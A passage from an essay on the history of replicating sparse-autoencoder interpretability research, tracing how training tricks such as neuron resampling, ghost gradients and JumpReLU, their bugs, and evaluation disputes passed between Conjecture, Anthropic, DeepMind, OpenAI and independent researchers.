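The team's results on a real language model, a six-layer transformer they had trained themselves, were much less clear. Two dictionaries of different sizes should largely agree if both have found the true features, but these often did not. The team estimated, with many caveats, that a network with a 256-dimensional residual stream might contain over 100,000 features. Sharkey later regretted publishing this figure because many readers had taken it too seriously. He also strongly suspected that the team had not trained its SAEs for long enough.

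The team published quickly so that others could start work, and left out the code to save effort. Sharkey has since estimated that the report brought this line of research forward by 0.1 to 4 months.

Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Riggs Smith repeated the experiments on artificial data in *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* (June 2023). Conjecture's code was proprietary, so they reimplemented it, with Sharkey answering their questions and Pierre Peigné giving them some of the code for generating the data. Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and Adam Shai had also replicated the result. Cunningham and Smith then released their code so that others would not have to start from scratch.

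By then, Conjecture's follow-up work had changed in ways the original report didn't describe. One of the team explained in the comments on *A small update to the Sparse Coding interim research report* (2023) that they had dropped their "pretty cursed" method for combining the two parts of the loss into a single measure. The comments also describe how Peigné set each feature's starting direction to a randomly chosen activation. This put the SAE ahead early in training, but it still took about as long as before to recover all the true features.

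Two weeks after the first replication, Cunningham reported in *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers* that he and Smith had also repeated all the core results of the follow-up on their own small transformer. They could now explain why the good settings lay along a diagonal line when Conjecture plotted its scores by penalty coefficient λ and dictionary size. Conjecture had divided the penalty by the number of features in the dictionary, so doubling the dictionary halved the effective penalty, and experimenters had to double λ to compensate. Without the division, one value of λ suited a wide range of dictionary sizes.

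The report's methods section initially omitted the division. A reader guessed from the charts that the team had used it, and a team member confirmed this in the comments and corrected the text. Cunningham and Smith copied the division along with the rest of the method, though a less faithful replication might have left it out by accident. They removed it only once they understood the diagonal lines. Sharkey later called the division a silly choice that had made the right settings harder to find.

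Huben then analysed these SAEs in *[Research Update] Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal* (2023), using weights that Cunningham had given him. He compared each feature with the most similar one in a larger dictionary. The features fell into two groups, one with similarities near 1 and the other with similarities around 0.3, about the same as for random directions. In a dictionary of 256 features, more than 90 percent belonged to the first group, compared with less than 25 percent in a dictionary of 4,096. Larger dictionaries still found more recurring features, but most of the features they added were directions that no other dictionary shared. Huben could not tell whether these were dead features, noise, or real features that the larger dictionary had missed.

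### Two papers within weeks of each other

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham, Ewart, Smith, Huben and Sharkey moved on to existing open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. They mostly studied the residual stream and used the same matrix for the encoder and decoder.

They measured how interpretable each feature was with an automated method adapted from OpenAI. GPT-4 reads passages on which the feature is active and writes a description of it. GPT-3.5 then uses the description to predict the feature's activity on other passages, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true activity. In the early layers, SAE features scored considerably higher than the alternatives, which included the directions of greatest variance. The advantage shrank in later layers and had almost disappeared by the last one. The reconstructions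 also lost information. When the team replaced Pythia-70M's layer-2 activations with the SAE's reconstructions, the model's perplexity, roughly the number of tokens it is choosing between, rose from 25 to 40.

The method worked less well on MLP layers. In one dictionary with twice as many features as the layer had neurons, fewer than half the features were active often enough to score.

Bricken and colleagues published their paper a few weeks later, in October 2023. They trained a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, then trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on its MLP layer. They concentrated on an SAE with 4,096 features. One of these features was active mainly on Arabic script, which accounted for 81 percent of the tokens on which it was active and 98 percent of those on which it was strongly active. Setting the feature to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic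 text. The team also trained a second transformer from a different random seed, and an SAE trained on it contained a very similar feature. The two features' activations had a correlation of 0.91.

They also measured how much of the layer's work the SAE captured:

loss recovered = (loss without the layer − loss with the reconstruction) / (loss without the layer − normal loss)

The result was 79 percent. Bricken and colleagues thought such percentages were overestimates, because a model with a whole layer deleted is an unusually easy baseline to beat.

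The two papers were only partly independent. The groups wrote their own code, studied different networks and different parts of them, and disagreed on details such as whether the encoder and decoder should share a matrix. But they had been in touch since the start. In its report, Conjecture thanked Bricken for his comments, and an Anthropic researcher wrote underneath it that Anthropic had been working on very similar things. Adam Jermyn of Anthropic gave feedback on the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, and four of that paper's authors commented on Anthropic's. Bricken and colleagues credit Sharkey's team with focusing on SAEs while Anthropic was still exploring them as one of several approaches.

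The two papers are therefore good evidence that SAEs find interpretable directions in more than one kind of network, but weaker evidence that the method's assumptions are right, since both groups assumed that features are sparse directions. Both groups also used the same automated scoring method. Anthropic found that the median score was higher for features from a transformer with shuffled weights than for features from the real one, and *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) later studied this problem. Researchers have nevertheless kept developing SAEs, which Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describe as a valuable tool.

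### What Anthropic wrote down for others

To make their experiments easier to reproduce, Bricken and colleagues trained their transformer on the Pile, a public collection of texts, instead of Anthropic's internal data. They also wrote an appendix of advice on training SAEs.

The appendix has much of the detail that papers usually leave out. To build the training data, the team ran the transformer on 40 million passages, kept the activations at 250 tokens from each and shuffled them, which gave 10 billion activations. The SAE then trained for a million steps on batches of 8,192 and never saw the same activation twice. The appendix lists conditions that seemed to produce more dead features, including a high learning rate, small batches and too many tokens from the same passage. It also has a recipe for reviving dead features, which the team called neuron resampling:

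1. At steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, find every feature that has not been active during the previous 12,500 steps.
2. Calculate the SAE's loss on 819,200 randomly chosen activations.
3. Give each of these activations a probability proportional to the square of its loss, so that one with twice the loss is four times as likely to come up.
4. For each dead feature, draw an activation with these probabilities, scale it to a length of 1, and make it the feature's new direction in the decoder.
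5. Point the feature's encoder weights the same way, but at only 0.2 times the average length for living features, and set its encoder bias to zero.
6. Reset the optimiser's stored values for every weight and bias that has changed.

Each revived feature therefore starts out pointing at something the SAE reconstructs badly. Its small encoder weights keep it only weakly active at first, so it does not disturb the rest of the network. Resampling still caused sudden jumps in the loss, and doing it too often made training fail.

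A single misreading could still derail a replication. The printed loss formula is much like the one above, with the squared errors summed over all the neurons. In a note, the team explains that they actually took the mean of the squared errors, while the penalty is a sum. With 512 neurons, a replicator who missed the note and used Anthropic's value of λ would apply a penalty 512 times too weak.

The appendix is also more reliable about what the team did than about why it worked. The modifications had accumulated during the project and could affect each other, so the team did not rigorously test each one separately. It ranked them roughly by importance and supported them with intuition and anecdotes. A reader could copy the whole method without knowing which steps were safe to skip.

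It was also hard to tell whether an SAE was good. Bricken and colleagues found no single measure of success that satisfied them, so they relied on reading examples, the reconstruction loss and charts of how often features were active. They also checked whether a dictionary contained a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, because this feature had turned up so consistently that its absence suggested a bug. They mentioned this check, a typical piece of informal tuning knowledge, only in an aside.

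In the author contributions statement, the other authors say it is hard to communicate how much work Bricken and Templeton put into the algorithms and settings. This is mainly a tribute to two colleagues, but it is also an acknowledgment that the appendix records the result of a long search but very little of the search itself.

### Nanda's replication

Anthropic had discussed preliminary results with several outsiders and invited them to comment on the paper. Nanda, who had left Anthropic by then, responded with a replication. A summary of it appears at the end of the paper, and the details are in his forum post, *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023).

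He wrote his own training code and used an open one-layer model from his library, TransformerLens. The model's neurons use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, and it was trained on a mix of web text and Python code. His dictionary had 16,384 features, eight times the number of neurons, which is the same ratio as in Anthropic's main SAE. Training the SAE on 2 billion tokens took about 12 hours on a single Nvidia A6000 graphics processor (GPU).

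| | Bricken and colleagues | Nanda |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the layer | 512 | 2,048 |
| Features in the SAE | 4,096 | 16,384 |
| Activations used in training | 8 billion | 2 billion |
| Loss recovered | 79% | 92% |
| Features that were never active | 4% | None |
| Features that were almost never active | 7% | About 60% |

Nanda concluded that the core results seemed to replicate. He set aside features that were almost never active, and six of the first eight others he examined seemed interpretable. One responded to headlines and raised the scores of tokens that begin with a capital letter. Another was active after phrases such as "and I" and predicted "'ll". This was not a rigorous study, and with a sample of eight, the true share of interpretable features could be anywhere from about 35 to 97 percent. Bricken and colleagues had much better evidence on this point, and the replication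 mainly shows that their result was not peculiar to Anthropic's code or model.

The 92 percent does not mean that Nanda's SAE was better than Anthropic's, because the models were different and an SAE can recover more of the loss by using more features at once. Nanda also reported that replacing every neuron with its average value, which removes all information about the input, recovered 25 percent. Measured from that baseline, his SAE recovered (92 − 25) / (100 − 25), or about 89 percent.

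Nanda also tested two secondary claims. Bricken and colleagues had argued that their features did not simply correspond to individual neurons. Nanda found that about 4 percent of his ordinary features depended mostly on one neuron and another 4 percent on two to ten, while the remaining 92 percent were spread over many. Cunningham had seen the same pattern in a small transformer. The second claim concerned whether the encoder and decoder should share a matrix. Nanda kept them separate, as Anthropic had, and the two vectors for each feature were only moderately similar, with a median cosine similarity of 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues had found that a shared matrix did no harm in the residual stream but left more dead features in MLP layers. All three groups' results therefore support separate matrices for MLP layers.

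### What went wrong

Nanda's first few SAEs failed because the penalty was too strong, and almost all their features died. He recognised the problem from how often the features were active, which Anthropic had recommended watching. Some trial and error was unavoidable because the right penalty depends on the size of the activations, which varies between models.

The decoder bug was more subtle. Each direction in the dictionary has to keep a length of 1. Bricken and colleagues had at first reset the lengths after every training step. They then found it slightly better to remove the part of each update that would lengthen or shorten the direction before applying it. Nanda did this but never reset the lengths, and the directions drifted. A step at right angles to a direction still makes it a little longer, by Pythagoras's theorem. If a direction of length 1 takes 10,000 such steps of 0.01, its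 length becomes

√(1 + 10,000 × 0.01²) = √2 ≈ 1.41

Anthropic's appendix introduces the second method with the word "instead", so a reader could easily conclude that this method makes resetting unnecessary. Nanda did not blame the wording for the bug. He warned that the bug might have affected his other results.

He did get one piece of advice directly from Anthropic's team, which was to avoid putting tokens from the same passage into the same training batch. He lacked the storage to shuffle all 2 billion activations in advance, so he kept a pool of activations from 1.5 million passages, drew batches from it at random, and refilled it whenever it was half empty. Tokens from one passage could still end up in neighbouring batches, which he thought might be harmful.

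This advice was already in the appendix, but Nanda learned from the conversation that this detail, among dozens of others, was worth some trouble. Authors can convey this in an appendix too, but only if they know which details matter and say so prominently.

For resampling, he took what he called "the lazy route" and gave the affected features new random weights instead of following the six-step recipe. He also resampled very rare features, because few were completely dead. Late in training, the rare features became slightly more active and rose above his cutoff, so his code stopped resetting them.

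About 60 percent of his features were active on fewer than one token in 10,000. Removing them lowered the loss recovered only from 92 to 91 percent. His dictionary was four times the size of Anthropic's but had less than twice as many ordinary features, roughly 6,600 compared with 3,600.

Nanda suspected that his simplified resampling caused the rare features, but he was not sure. He also used half of Anthropic's batch size and a quarter of its data, and his decoder had a bug. When he later trained SAEs on a two-layer model with the same settings, most of the rare features were gone and some features were truly dead instead, but he had also switched from the neurons' activations to the layer's output. No one tested these differences one at a time to find the cause.

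Comparing 60 percent with 7 percent also makes the replication look worse than it was, because the 7 percent came from a fairly small dictionary. A few months later, Anthropic's researchers pointed out that most features in their very wide SAEs were also rare, even with the full resampling recipe, so the recipe alone was not enough to prevent them.

In this case, the paper was nearly enough for an expert to replicate the main result. Nanda did so with his own code and one piece of advice. The most likely known cause of his biggest discrepancy was a step he had read about and chosen to simplify. It is harder to say how someone without his experience would have handled a batch of SAEs in which almost every feature was dead.

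### Thousands of features with one direction

Bricken and colleagues had already noticed the rare features. In many of their SAEs, features formed two clusters according to how often they were active. Almost all the features in the more active cluster were interpretable, but almost none in the less active one were. Bricken and colleagues suspected that SAE training produced the less active cluster, and that this cluster might partly explain the two groups Huben had found.

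Nanda found that the encoder vectors of his rare features were nearly identical. Of these vectors, 97.5 percent had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with their average, and on one input, 95 percent of the rare features were active together. But their decoder vectors pointed in many different directions, so thousands of features were detecting the same thing and adding unrelated vectors to the reconstruction.

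When he trained a second SAE on the same model from a new random seed, its rare features pointed in almost exactly the same direction as the first SAE's. This suggested to him that the direction was a property of the language model rather than an accident of training. He tried to work out what it meant from the texts that activated it, the neurons it involved and the tokens it promoted, but could not. He then trained an SAE that could not use this direction, and it formed a new cluster of rare features around a different one.

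A commenter on the post suggested that the rare features might have been becoming dead. A feature that never helps the reconstruction only adds to the loss when it is active, so training pushes it towards whatever encoder direction makes it active least often. All useless features would therefore move towards the same direction, or the next best if that one was unavailable. The texts that still activated them would have nothing in common. Nanda found this explanation persuasive.

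In February 2024, Templeton and two colleagues returned to the question in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, a collection of informal research notes. They credited Nanda with the discovery and identified the direction. The rare features put almost all their encoder weight on a few of the transformer's neurons that are only weakly active on any text.

Their explanation depends on the bias b_d, which the SAE subtracts from every activation before encoding it. Suppose a neuron's activation is always close to zero and its entry in b_d is 0.2. The encoder then receives about −0.2 from this neuron on every input. If a feature gives the neuron a weight of 3, this adds

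3 × (−0.2) = −0.6

to the feature's total every time, which has the same effect as lowering its bias by 0.6. The weight on a quiet neuron has become a second way to switch the feature off.

When a feature without a useful decoder direction becomes active, training reduces its activity by lowering the feature's bias, increasing its weights on the quiet neurons and pushing its other weights towards zero. The quiet neurons are the same for every feature, so all the useless features end up with nearly the same encoder vector. Their decoder directions, however, remained indistinguishable from random ones.

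This also explains Nanda's most puzzling observation, that both of his SAEs found the same direction. Both were trained on the same transformer, with the same quiet neurons. He was right that the direction reflected something about the model, but the features that shared it were still a by-product of training. So finding the same feature with a new SAE seed does not show that the language model uses it.

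Templeton and colleagues confirmed some implications of their account on larger models, though they asked readers to treat the notes like preliminary results a colleague might share at a lab meeting. They concluded that the rare features arose because the penalty killed features before they reached a useful direction, a problem they called a constant struggle in training SAEs. They also discussed a newer remedy, ghost gradients, which had helped considerably on one-layer models but made little difference in early tests on larger ones.

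## 2024: How advice on training sparse autoencoders spread between labs

In January 2024, Anthropic's researchers proposed ghost gradients to replace neuron resampling, their first remedy for dead features in sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They described the method in the informal *Circuits Updates*, and other groups adopted it within weeks. Several early implementations, including Anthropic's own, contained errors, and by April Anthropic had stopped using the method.

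### A push for features that never activate

The encoder gives a dead feature a negative number on every input, and ReLU turns it into zero. Slightly different encoder weights would still give zero, so training has no way to tell which change would help. Resampling overwrites dead features at intervals, whereas ghost gradients push them a little at every step. Adam Jermyn and Adly Templeton of Anthropic described the procedure in words:

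1. Run the SAE as usual and calculate the error e = x − x̂, the part of the activation it failed to reconstruct.
2. Run the activation through the dead features alone, with an exponential in place of ReLU. A feature counts as dead if it has not been active for 2 million tokens.
3. Scale their combined output to half the length of e.
4. Measure the squared distance between this scaled output and e.
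5. Rescale the result to the size of the ordinary reconstruction error and add it to the loss.

As a formula, the extra term is

ghost loss = s · ‖γ · W_d · exp(z) − e‖²

Here z contains the encoder's pre-activation values for the dead features, and W_d contains their decoder directions. The scaling factors in steps 3 and 5 are γ and s, which training treats as constants.

Suppose the encoder gives a dead feature the value −3. ReLU returns zero and has zero slope there. The exponential returns about 0.05 with a slope of 0.05, so training has a gradient showing that a higher value would produce a larger output. A larger output is usually closer to the error it should match, because step 3 has made it too short. Training therefore raises the encoder's value if the feature points roughly the right way, and turns the decoder direction towards the error. A feature that becomes active again should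 then already point towards something the SAE reconstructs badly.

Jermyn and Templeton reported that the method left very few dead features, often none, and produced SAEs at least as good as resampled ones with the same number of living features. It roughly doubled the computation, but they thought this was often worthwhile because more than half the features in a very large SAE could die even with resampling.

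### An error that a second change concealed

Joseph Bloom was a participant in the research training programme MATS, with Nanda and Arthur Conmy as mentors. He added ghost gradients to his code about a week after learning of them. On 2 February he released 12 SAEs for GPT-2 small, one for the residual stream before each layer, and described them in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (Bloom, 2024). Each had about 25,000 features. Training one took 3 hours on 300 million tokens, whereas an earlier SAE of similar quality, with 50,000 features, had taken him 20 hours on a billion tokens.

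Bloom attributed the improvement to three pieces of advice. The first was to use ghost gradients, and the second, from Conmy, was to raise the learning rate gradually at the start of training. The third was to initialize the decoder bias at the geometric median of the activations, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. Bricken and colleagues had recommended this in 2023, but Bloom and his mentors had not yet tried it because they had many other ideas for changes. Like Nanda, they had the written advice but no indication of how much it mattered.

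By the next day, a reader had found an error in the code, which computed exp(ReLU(z)) instead of exp(z). For a dead feature, z is negative, so ReLU(z) is 0 and the exponential is always 1. The encoder of a dead feature therefore received no gradient, although the method was designed to supply one. Even so, the SAEs for the last six layers had no dead features.

Bloom investigated and found that he had also halved the number of features when he added ghost gradients, and a smaller SAE tends to have fewer dead features anyway. He had credited ghost gradients with an improvement that came largely from the smaller size. A correct implementation reduced the number of dead features further. The post described the method correctly, so a reader without access to the code could hardly have found the mistake.

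An undated, unsigned web page, *A note on ghost grads*, corrects a different mistake, which its author had seen in "a couple of independent implementations". These programs added the decoder bias b_d to the dead features' output before comparing it with the error, although the ordinary reconstruction x̂ already includes the bias. If an activation is 10, the bias is 6 and the living features contribute 3, the error is 1. Ignoring scaling, the dead features should supply that 1, but adding the bias again would require them to supply −5.

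Anthropic's wording may have encouraged this, because Anthropic described step 2 as a second forward pass of the autoencoder using only the dead neurons, and a forward pass normally ends by adding the decoder bias. The web page avoids the ambiguity by deriving the formula in a few lines from the purpose of the method.

### Why Anthropic's own bug helped

In its February notes, Anthropic also reported a bug. Its code had marked every feature as dead for the first part of training, so ghost gradients had acted on all of them. Fixing the bug made the SAEs worse. Anyone who had carefully followed the January description would therefore have used a slightly less effective procedure than Anthropic's. The team said it did not have a great understanding of why or when ghost gradients helped.

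Senthooran Rajamanoharan of Google DeepMind offered an explanation on 19 April. He had tested ghost gradients on three kinds of activation, in models ranging from a one-layer model to Pythia-2.8B. The method kept features alive, but SAEs trained with it typically recovered less of the model's loss than SAEs trained with resampling at the same number of active features. He worked out the gradient of the extra loss term and noticed that its effect on each dead feature depended on how many others were dead.

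The cause is step 3, which fixes the length of the dead features' combined output. If 1,000 features are dead, they share the push. If only one is dead, it gets all of it. Rajamanoharan saw no reason why reviving one feature should depend on the number of other dead ones, so he multiplied the ghost loss by the share of features that were dead. In an SAE with 10,000 features, this works out roughly as follows:

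| Dead features | Push on each, original | Multiplied by | Push on each, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1/1,000 | 0.1 | 1/10,000 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.0001 | 1/10,000 |

The rescaled version did consistently better than the original and about as well as resampling.

It may also explain Anthropic's lucky bug. Treating every feature as dead spreads the push over the whole dictionary, so no single feature gets too much. If this is right, the bug should help the original method and make no difference to the rescaled one. When Rajamanoharan tested both, the original improved steadily the longer he treated all features as dead, up to 100,000 steps, while the rescaled version hardly changed. He offered the explanation as a conjecture, but the comparison is good evidence for it.

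DeepMind's training runs also occasionally failed completely, because a feature marked as dead would sometimes activate strongly and make the exponential enormous. For z = 10, it returns about 22,000. The remedy was to use exp(min(z, 0)), which never exceeds 1 and leaves truly dead features unaffected. Bloom's erroneous formula, which also runs without an error message, amounts to exp(max(z, 0)). This removes the gradient for dead features and still grows exponentially when z is large.

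DeepMind's team found no clear winner between resampling and rescaled ghost gradients, and kept resampling as its default. Resampling did relatively better on the activations of MLP neurons, and ghost gradients on the output of the MLP layer. This surprised the team because the output is just a linear transformation of the activations. The team suspected it had not tuned the settings enough for each.

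### Advice that depended on the rest of the recipe

By the time DeepMind fixed ghost gradients, Anthropic, which had invented the method, no longer needed it. In March, Anthropic announced that several of its earlier improvements no longer made a meaningful difference, because other changes, including bug fixes, had superseded them. It also added warnings to the January and February notes that its views on ghost gradients had changed.

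DeepMind had also tried three other suggestions from Anthropic's February notes:

- **Setting Adam's beta1 to zero.** Adam is the algorithm that updates the weights, and beta1 controls how much each update depends on earlier gradients. Zero sometimes helped and never hurt, so DeepMind adopted it.
- **Letting decoder directions be shorter than 1.** The lengths split into two groups, which roughly separated useful features from less useful ones. The SAEs did not get better or worse, and DeepMind did not adopt the change.
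- **No longer subtracting the decoder bias from the input.** This made results slightly worse with beta1 at its usual value, and made little difference with beta1 at zero. DeepMind kept the subtraction.

The full recipe in Anthropic's April notes differs from DeepMind's choices on all three suggestions. It sets beta1 back to 0.9, no longer subtracts the decoder bias in the encoder, and lets the decoder directions have any length. DeepMind had adopted the one suggestion that Anthropic dropped and rejected the two that Anthropic kept in some form. DeepMind knew from the March notes that beta1 no longer mattered to Anthropic.

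Neither lab necessarily made a mistake. DeepMind's third result shows that the effect of one change can depend on another, and the March notes suggest that some of Anthropic's tricks had been compensating for bugs. Advice such as "set beta1 to zero" therefore applies to one training program at one time, and an outsider with a different program has to test it again.

The change that Anthropic considered the most important concerned the sparsity penalty:

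penalty = λ · (f_1 · ‖d_1‖ + … + f_m · ‖d_m‖)

Here f_i is the activity of feature i and ‖d_i‖ is the length of its decoder direction. Because the new penalty includes this length, an SAE can't lower the penalty by lengthening a direction. Programmers no longer have to hold every length at 1, so anyone who used the new penalty could not make Nanda's decoder error.

The recipe also made it easier to choose λ, which Nanda had found by trial and error. Anthropic multiplied all the activations by a constant, so that their average length was the square root of the number of dimensions, and recommended λ = 5 as a default for any model. The team raised λ from zero to its full value over the first 5 percent of the training steps. Each feature's encoder weights started out equal to its decoder direction. Less than 1 percent of the features were dead at the end, so the team used neither resampling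 nor ghost gradients.

Anthropic had tested this recipe with up to a few million features, and had not checked separately whether each part was necessary. The recipe did not permanently solve the problem of dead features. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), a paper from OpenAI, reports that a larger Anthropic SAE from 2024 had 34 million features, of which only 12 million were alive.

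OpenAI kept the idea behind ghost gradients in its solution. Gao and colleagues first replaced the penalty with a rule called TopK, which keeps the k most active features on each input and sets the rest to zero, so the experimenter can choose the number of active features directly. They then added a loss term that they describe as similar to ghost gradients. The term uses the 512 or so dead features with the highest values to reconstruct the error, and it has a weight of 1/32 in the loss. This added only about 10 percent more computation. They also started the encoder weights parallel to the decoder directions, as Anthropic had done at about the same time.

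Without any countermeasures, up to 90 percent of the features died in OpenAI's tests. With both countermeasures, 7 percent were dead in an SAE with 16 million features trained on GPT-4. The team also removed one countermeasure at a time and found that both contributed. Anthropic's April notes include no such experiments. One of the countermeasures was a simplified form of ghost gradients, used in a different kind of SAE.

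### One set of weights, two sets of figures

Bloom's SAEs also led to a dispute about measurement. Samuel Marks, who had released an SAE library called dictionary_learning in 2023, downloaded two of them and ran his own evaluation code. He posted his results under Bloom's article. These are his figures on OpenWebText, the collection of texts that Bloom had used for training:

| | Bloom | Marks |
|---|---|---|
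| Active features per token, layer 1 | 14.7 | 15 |
| Active features per token, layer 7 | 57.3 | 59.2 |
| Variance explained, layer 1 | 98% | 95% |
| Variance explained, layer 7 | 93% | 86% |
| Living features, layer 1 | 83% | 46% |
| Living features, layer 7 | 100% | 96% |
| Model's loss with the SAE, layer 1 | 3.33 | 6.45 |
| Model's loss with the SAE, layer 7 | 3.45 | 4.38 |

GPT-2 small has a loss of about 3.3 by itself. Replacing its layer-1 activations with the SAE's reconstructions did almost no damage by Bloom's figures (a loss of 3.33) but severely damaged the model by Marks's (6.45). A loss of 3.33 corresponds to choosing between about 28 tokens, and a loss of 6.45 to choosing between more than 600. Marks thought the bug was equally likely to be in his code or in Bloom's.

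They could explain some of the smaller differences quickly. Marks had counted live features on only 8,192 tokens, so a feature that is active on one token in 10,000 could easily look dead. Bloom had forgotten to subtract the mean when he calculated the variance, but correcting this barely changed his figures.

The loss was harder to explain. Marks suspected that Bloom had included padding, the filler tokens that bring short texts up to a standard length. Bloom suspected that Marks had used the wrong activations or a different dataset. Marks's second run, shown in the table, ruled out the dataset. Bloom then loaded one of Marks's SAEs into his own code, got terrible results, and thought the cause was a difference in how the two programs handled the decoder bias. Correcting for this gave reasonable figures. But Marks's code already handled the bias the same way as Bloom's, and when Bloom tried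 the correction on the rest of Marks's SAEs, it worked for only some.

Logan Riggs Smith, who had helped replicate Conjecture's SAE experiments in 2023, found why Marks's results differed from Bloom's. Bloom had trained and evaluated his SAEs on passages of 128 tokens, while Marks had used passages of any length. The reconstructions were good for the first 128 tokens and became much worse after that. When Marks limited his test to 128 tokens, he obtained Bloom's results.

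Both sets of figures were therefore correct, for different inputs. Marks's SAEs for a Pythia model did not deteriorate in this way, although he had trained them on passages no longer than Bloom's. He suggested two possible reasons. The first was that GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each position in a text, so positions beyond 128 would be unlike those in the SAE's training data, while Pythia represents position differently. The second was that he had trained on passages of varying lengths.

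Bloom's article lists the learning rate, the penalty, the number of tokens and the method for shuffling activations, but not the length of the passages. He had no reason to think the length mattered, and its effect surprised him. The laser builders Collins studied had left out details for the same reason. The public weights made it possible to detect the problem, and it took three people who knew the code well to explain it. OpenAI trained its SAEs on even shorter passages, of 64 tokens, but stated this in the paper.

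### Settings in libraries

Shared software now includes much of this knowledge. Bloom's code, which he called "pretty crazy" in February 2024, grew into SAELens, a library he developed with Curt Tigges, Anthony Duong and David Chanin. Users can download trained SAEs with a single command, including those in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection for its open Gemma models. A student can therefore study SAE features without training an SAE or learning most of the skills described above.

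People who train their own SAEs can start from someone else's settings. SAELens' guide *Training Sparse Autoencoders* explains that every SAE trained with the library comes with a configuration file, and advises readers to copy the values. Passage length is one of the settings, so Marks would have found the figure he was missing in the file.

Marks's dictionary_learning developed in a similar way. In *Adam Karvonen's Shortform*, Karvonen lists eight tested types of SAE in the library and puts the cost of training six SAEs with 16,000 features each at about $1.20. Early in 2024, Bloom had estimated $10 for a single SAE with 50,000 features, trained on five times as many tokens. The library also works with *SAEBench*, a common set of tests published by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), whose 15 authors include Bloom and Marks. Two users who run the same test on the same SAE can expect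 the same number, though the test may not measure the right thing.

Libraries also preserve advice after it goes out of date. To address this, the SAELens guide now marks three types of SAE as "legacy", including the classic design with an L1 penalty and OpenAI's TopK. It recommends BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active features across a batch instead of the number on each input, and JumpReLU, which Rajamanoharan and his colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2024.

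### The recipe of January 2025

JumpReLU took advice in the opposite direction, from DeepMind to Anthropic. Each feature learns its own threshold θ, and the SAE passes on the encoder's value z only if it is higher:

JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

In January 2025, Anthropic published a new recipe based on this design, with three main additions:

1. The sparsity penalty for a feature is tanh(4 · f · ‖d‖), multiplied by λ. This function levels off. A feature of strength 0.25 costs 0.76, one of strength 1 costs 0.999, and one of strength 2 costs hardly any more. Strong features therefore have no reason to shrink, as they do under an L1 penalty.
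2. A small extra penalty, called the pre-act loss, applies to features that are not active. Anthropic found it extremely helpful against dead features.
3. At the start, the encoder biases are set so that about 10,000 features are active on every input. The sparsity penalty then grows throughout training.

Anthropic had already tried a tanh penalty in February 2024 and put it aside. The penalty improved the measurements, often by a wide margin, but produced many features that were active very frequently and hard to interpret. The 2025 notes do not explain what had changed, though the thresholds may have solved the problem.

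At first hardly anyone outside Anthropic used the recipe. *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, a forum post from later in 2025, attributes this to the lack of example code, benchmarks and theoretical justification. Most people who trained SAEs had also given up on JumpReLU by then. DeepMind's version needed about 2 billion tokens, and for the first billion it seemed not to work because raising the penalty had no visible effect. The post's author tried Anthropic's version for a comparison in another paper and found that it trained as easily as a classic SAE. On one set of tests, it did better than BatchTopK when many features were active. SAELens now includes Anthropic's version, with Anthropic's values as defaults.

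As far as the post shows, this replication succeeded from text alone. The recipe contained everything an experienced person needed, but it had little influence until someone turned it into code.

### Informal updates compared with papers

Anthropic's updates included things that a conference paper would probably omit, such as a bug that had improved the results, a promising penalty that had failed, and a recommendation from two months earlier that no longer held. Google DeepMind modelled its progress update on Anthropic's and used it to publish replications and negative results that did not meet its standard for a paper. Rajamanoharan's repair of ghost gradients probably would not have appeared otherwise.

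They were also fast, which mattered because methods changed quickly. Between October 2023 and January 2025, Anthropic described four different ways of dealing with dead features. If a paper on one of these, ghost gradients, had spent six months in review, the inventors would have dropped the method before the paper came out.

But this advice was checked less carefully. Anthropic's January 2025 notes originally gave the range for the decoder's starting weights as 1/n instead of 1/√n, where n is the number of dimensions. For the smaller Gemma 2 model, which has 2,304 dimensions, this would have made the weights 48 times too small. Anthropic corrected this, but the same notes still recommend a λ of around 10 in one place and 20 in another. The formula for the pre-act loss also seems to contain a mistake. It uses the feature's output, which is zero for every inactive feature, so the loss would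 not change a dead feature's encoder weights. The name suggests that Anthropic meant the value before the threshold. DeepMind's update has similar problems. It describes ghost gradients as scaling the dead features' output to half the length of the input, whereas Anthropic had used half the length of the error. If DeepMind's code also used the input, DeepMind had tested a somewhat different method.

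The more serious gap is that Anthropic's updates don't explain why ghost gradients became unnecessary. Readers of the January 2024 notes can learn from Anthropic's notices that the method is out of date, and the April notes contain the recipe that replaced it. But that recipe changed the penalty, the starting weights, the data scaling and the training schedule together, and Anthropic did not test each change separately. Readers therefore can't tell which changes were responsible, or whether ghost gradients would still help someone who had adopted only some of them. OpenAI's team removed the parts of its method one at a time, so its paper can be used to settle that sort of question for its own SAEs.

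At any point in 2024, the latest update was probably the best source for someone who wanted to train a good SAE. A paper that tested each component separately was more useful to someone whose set-up differed from the original, as was true of most people training SAEs by 2025.

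## 2024 to 2026: Known circuits and features tested with new seeds, metrics and controls

Most replicators before 2024 tried to reproduce a result under roughly the original conditions. Several groups then took results that others had already reproduced and changed one condition, such as the metric for scoring a circuit, the random seed, or whether the network had been trained. Some of the best-known findings held up only in part.

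### One circuit, two scores

According to its discoverers, the indirect-object circuit achieves 87 percent of GPT-2 small's performance. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) kept the model and circuit the same but varied the details of the test. Some versions gave scores above 100 percent and others below zero.

The choice of what to put in place of the activations outside the circuit can decide the result. Suppose a model's preference for the right name is the product of two parts. Part A outputs 2 on every prompt, which tells later layers that a name comes next. Part B works out which name it should be and outputs 1.5. The model's score is 2 × 1.5 = 3. Now test a circuit that contains only B:

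- If A's output is replaced with its average over many prompts, which is 2, the circuit scores 3 and its faithfulness is 100 percent.
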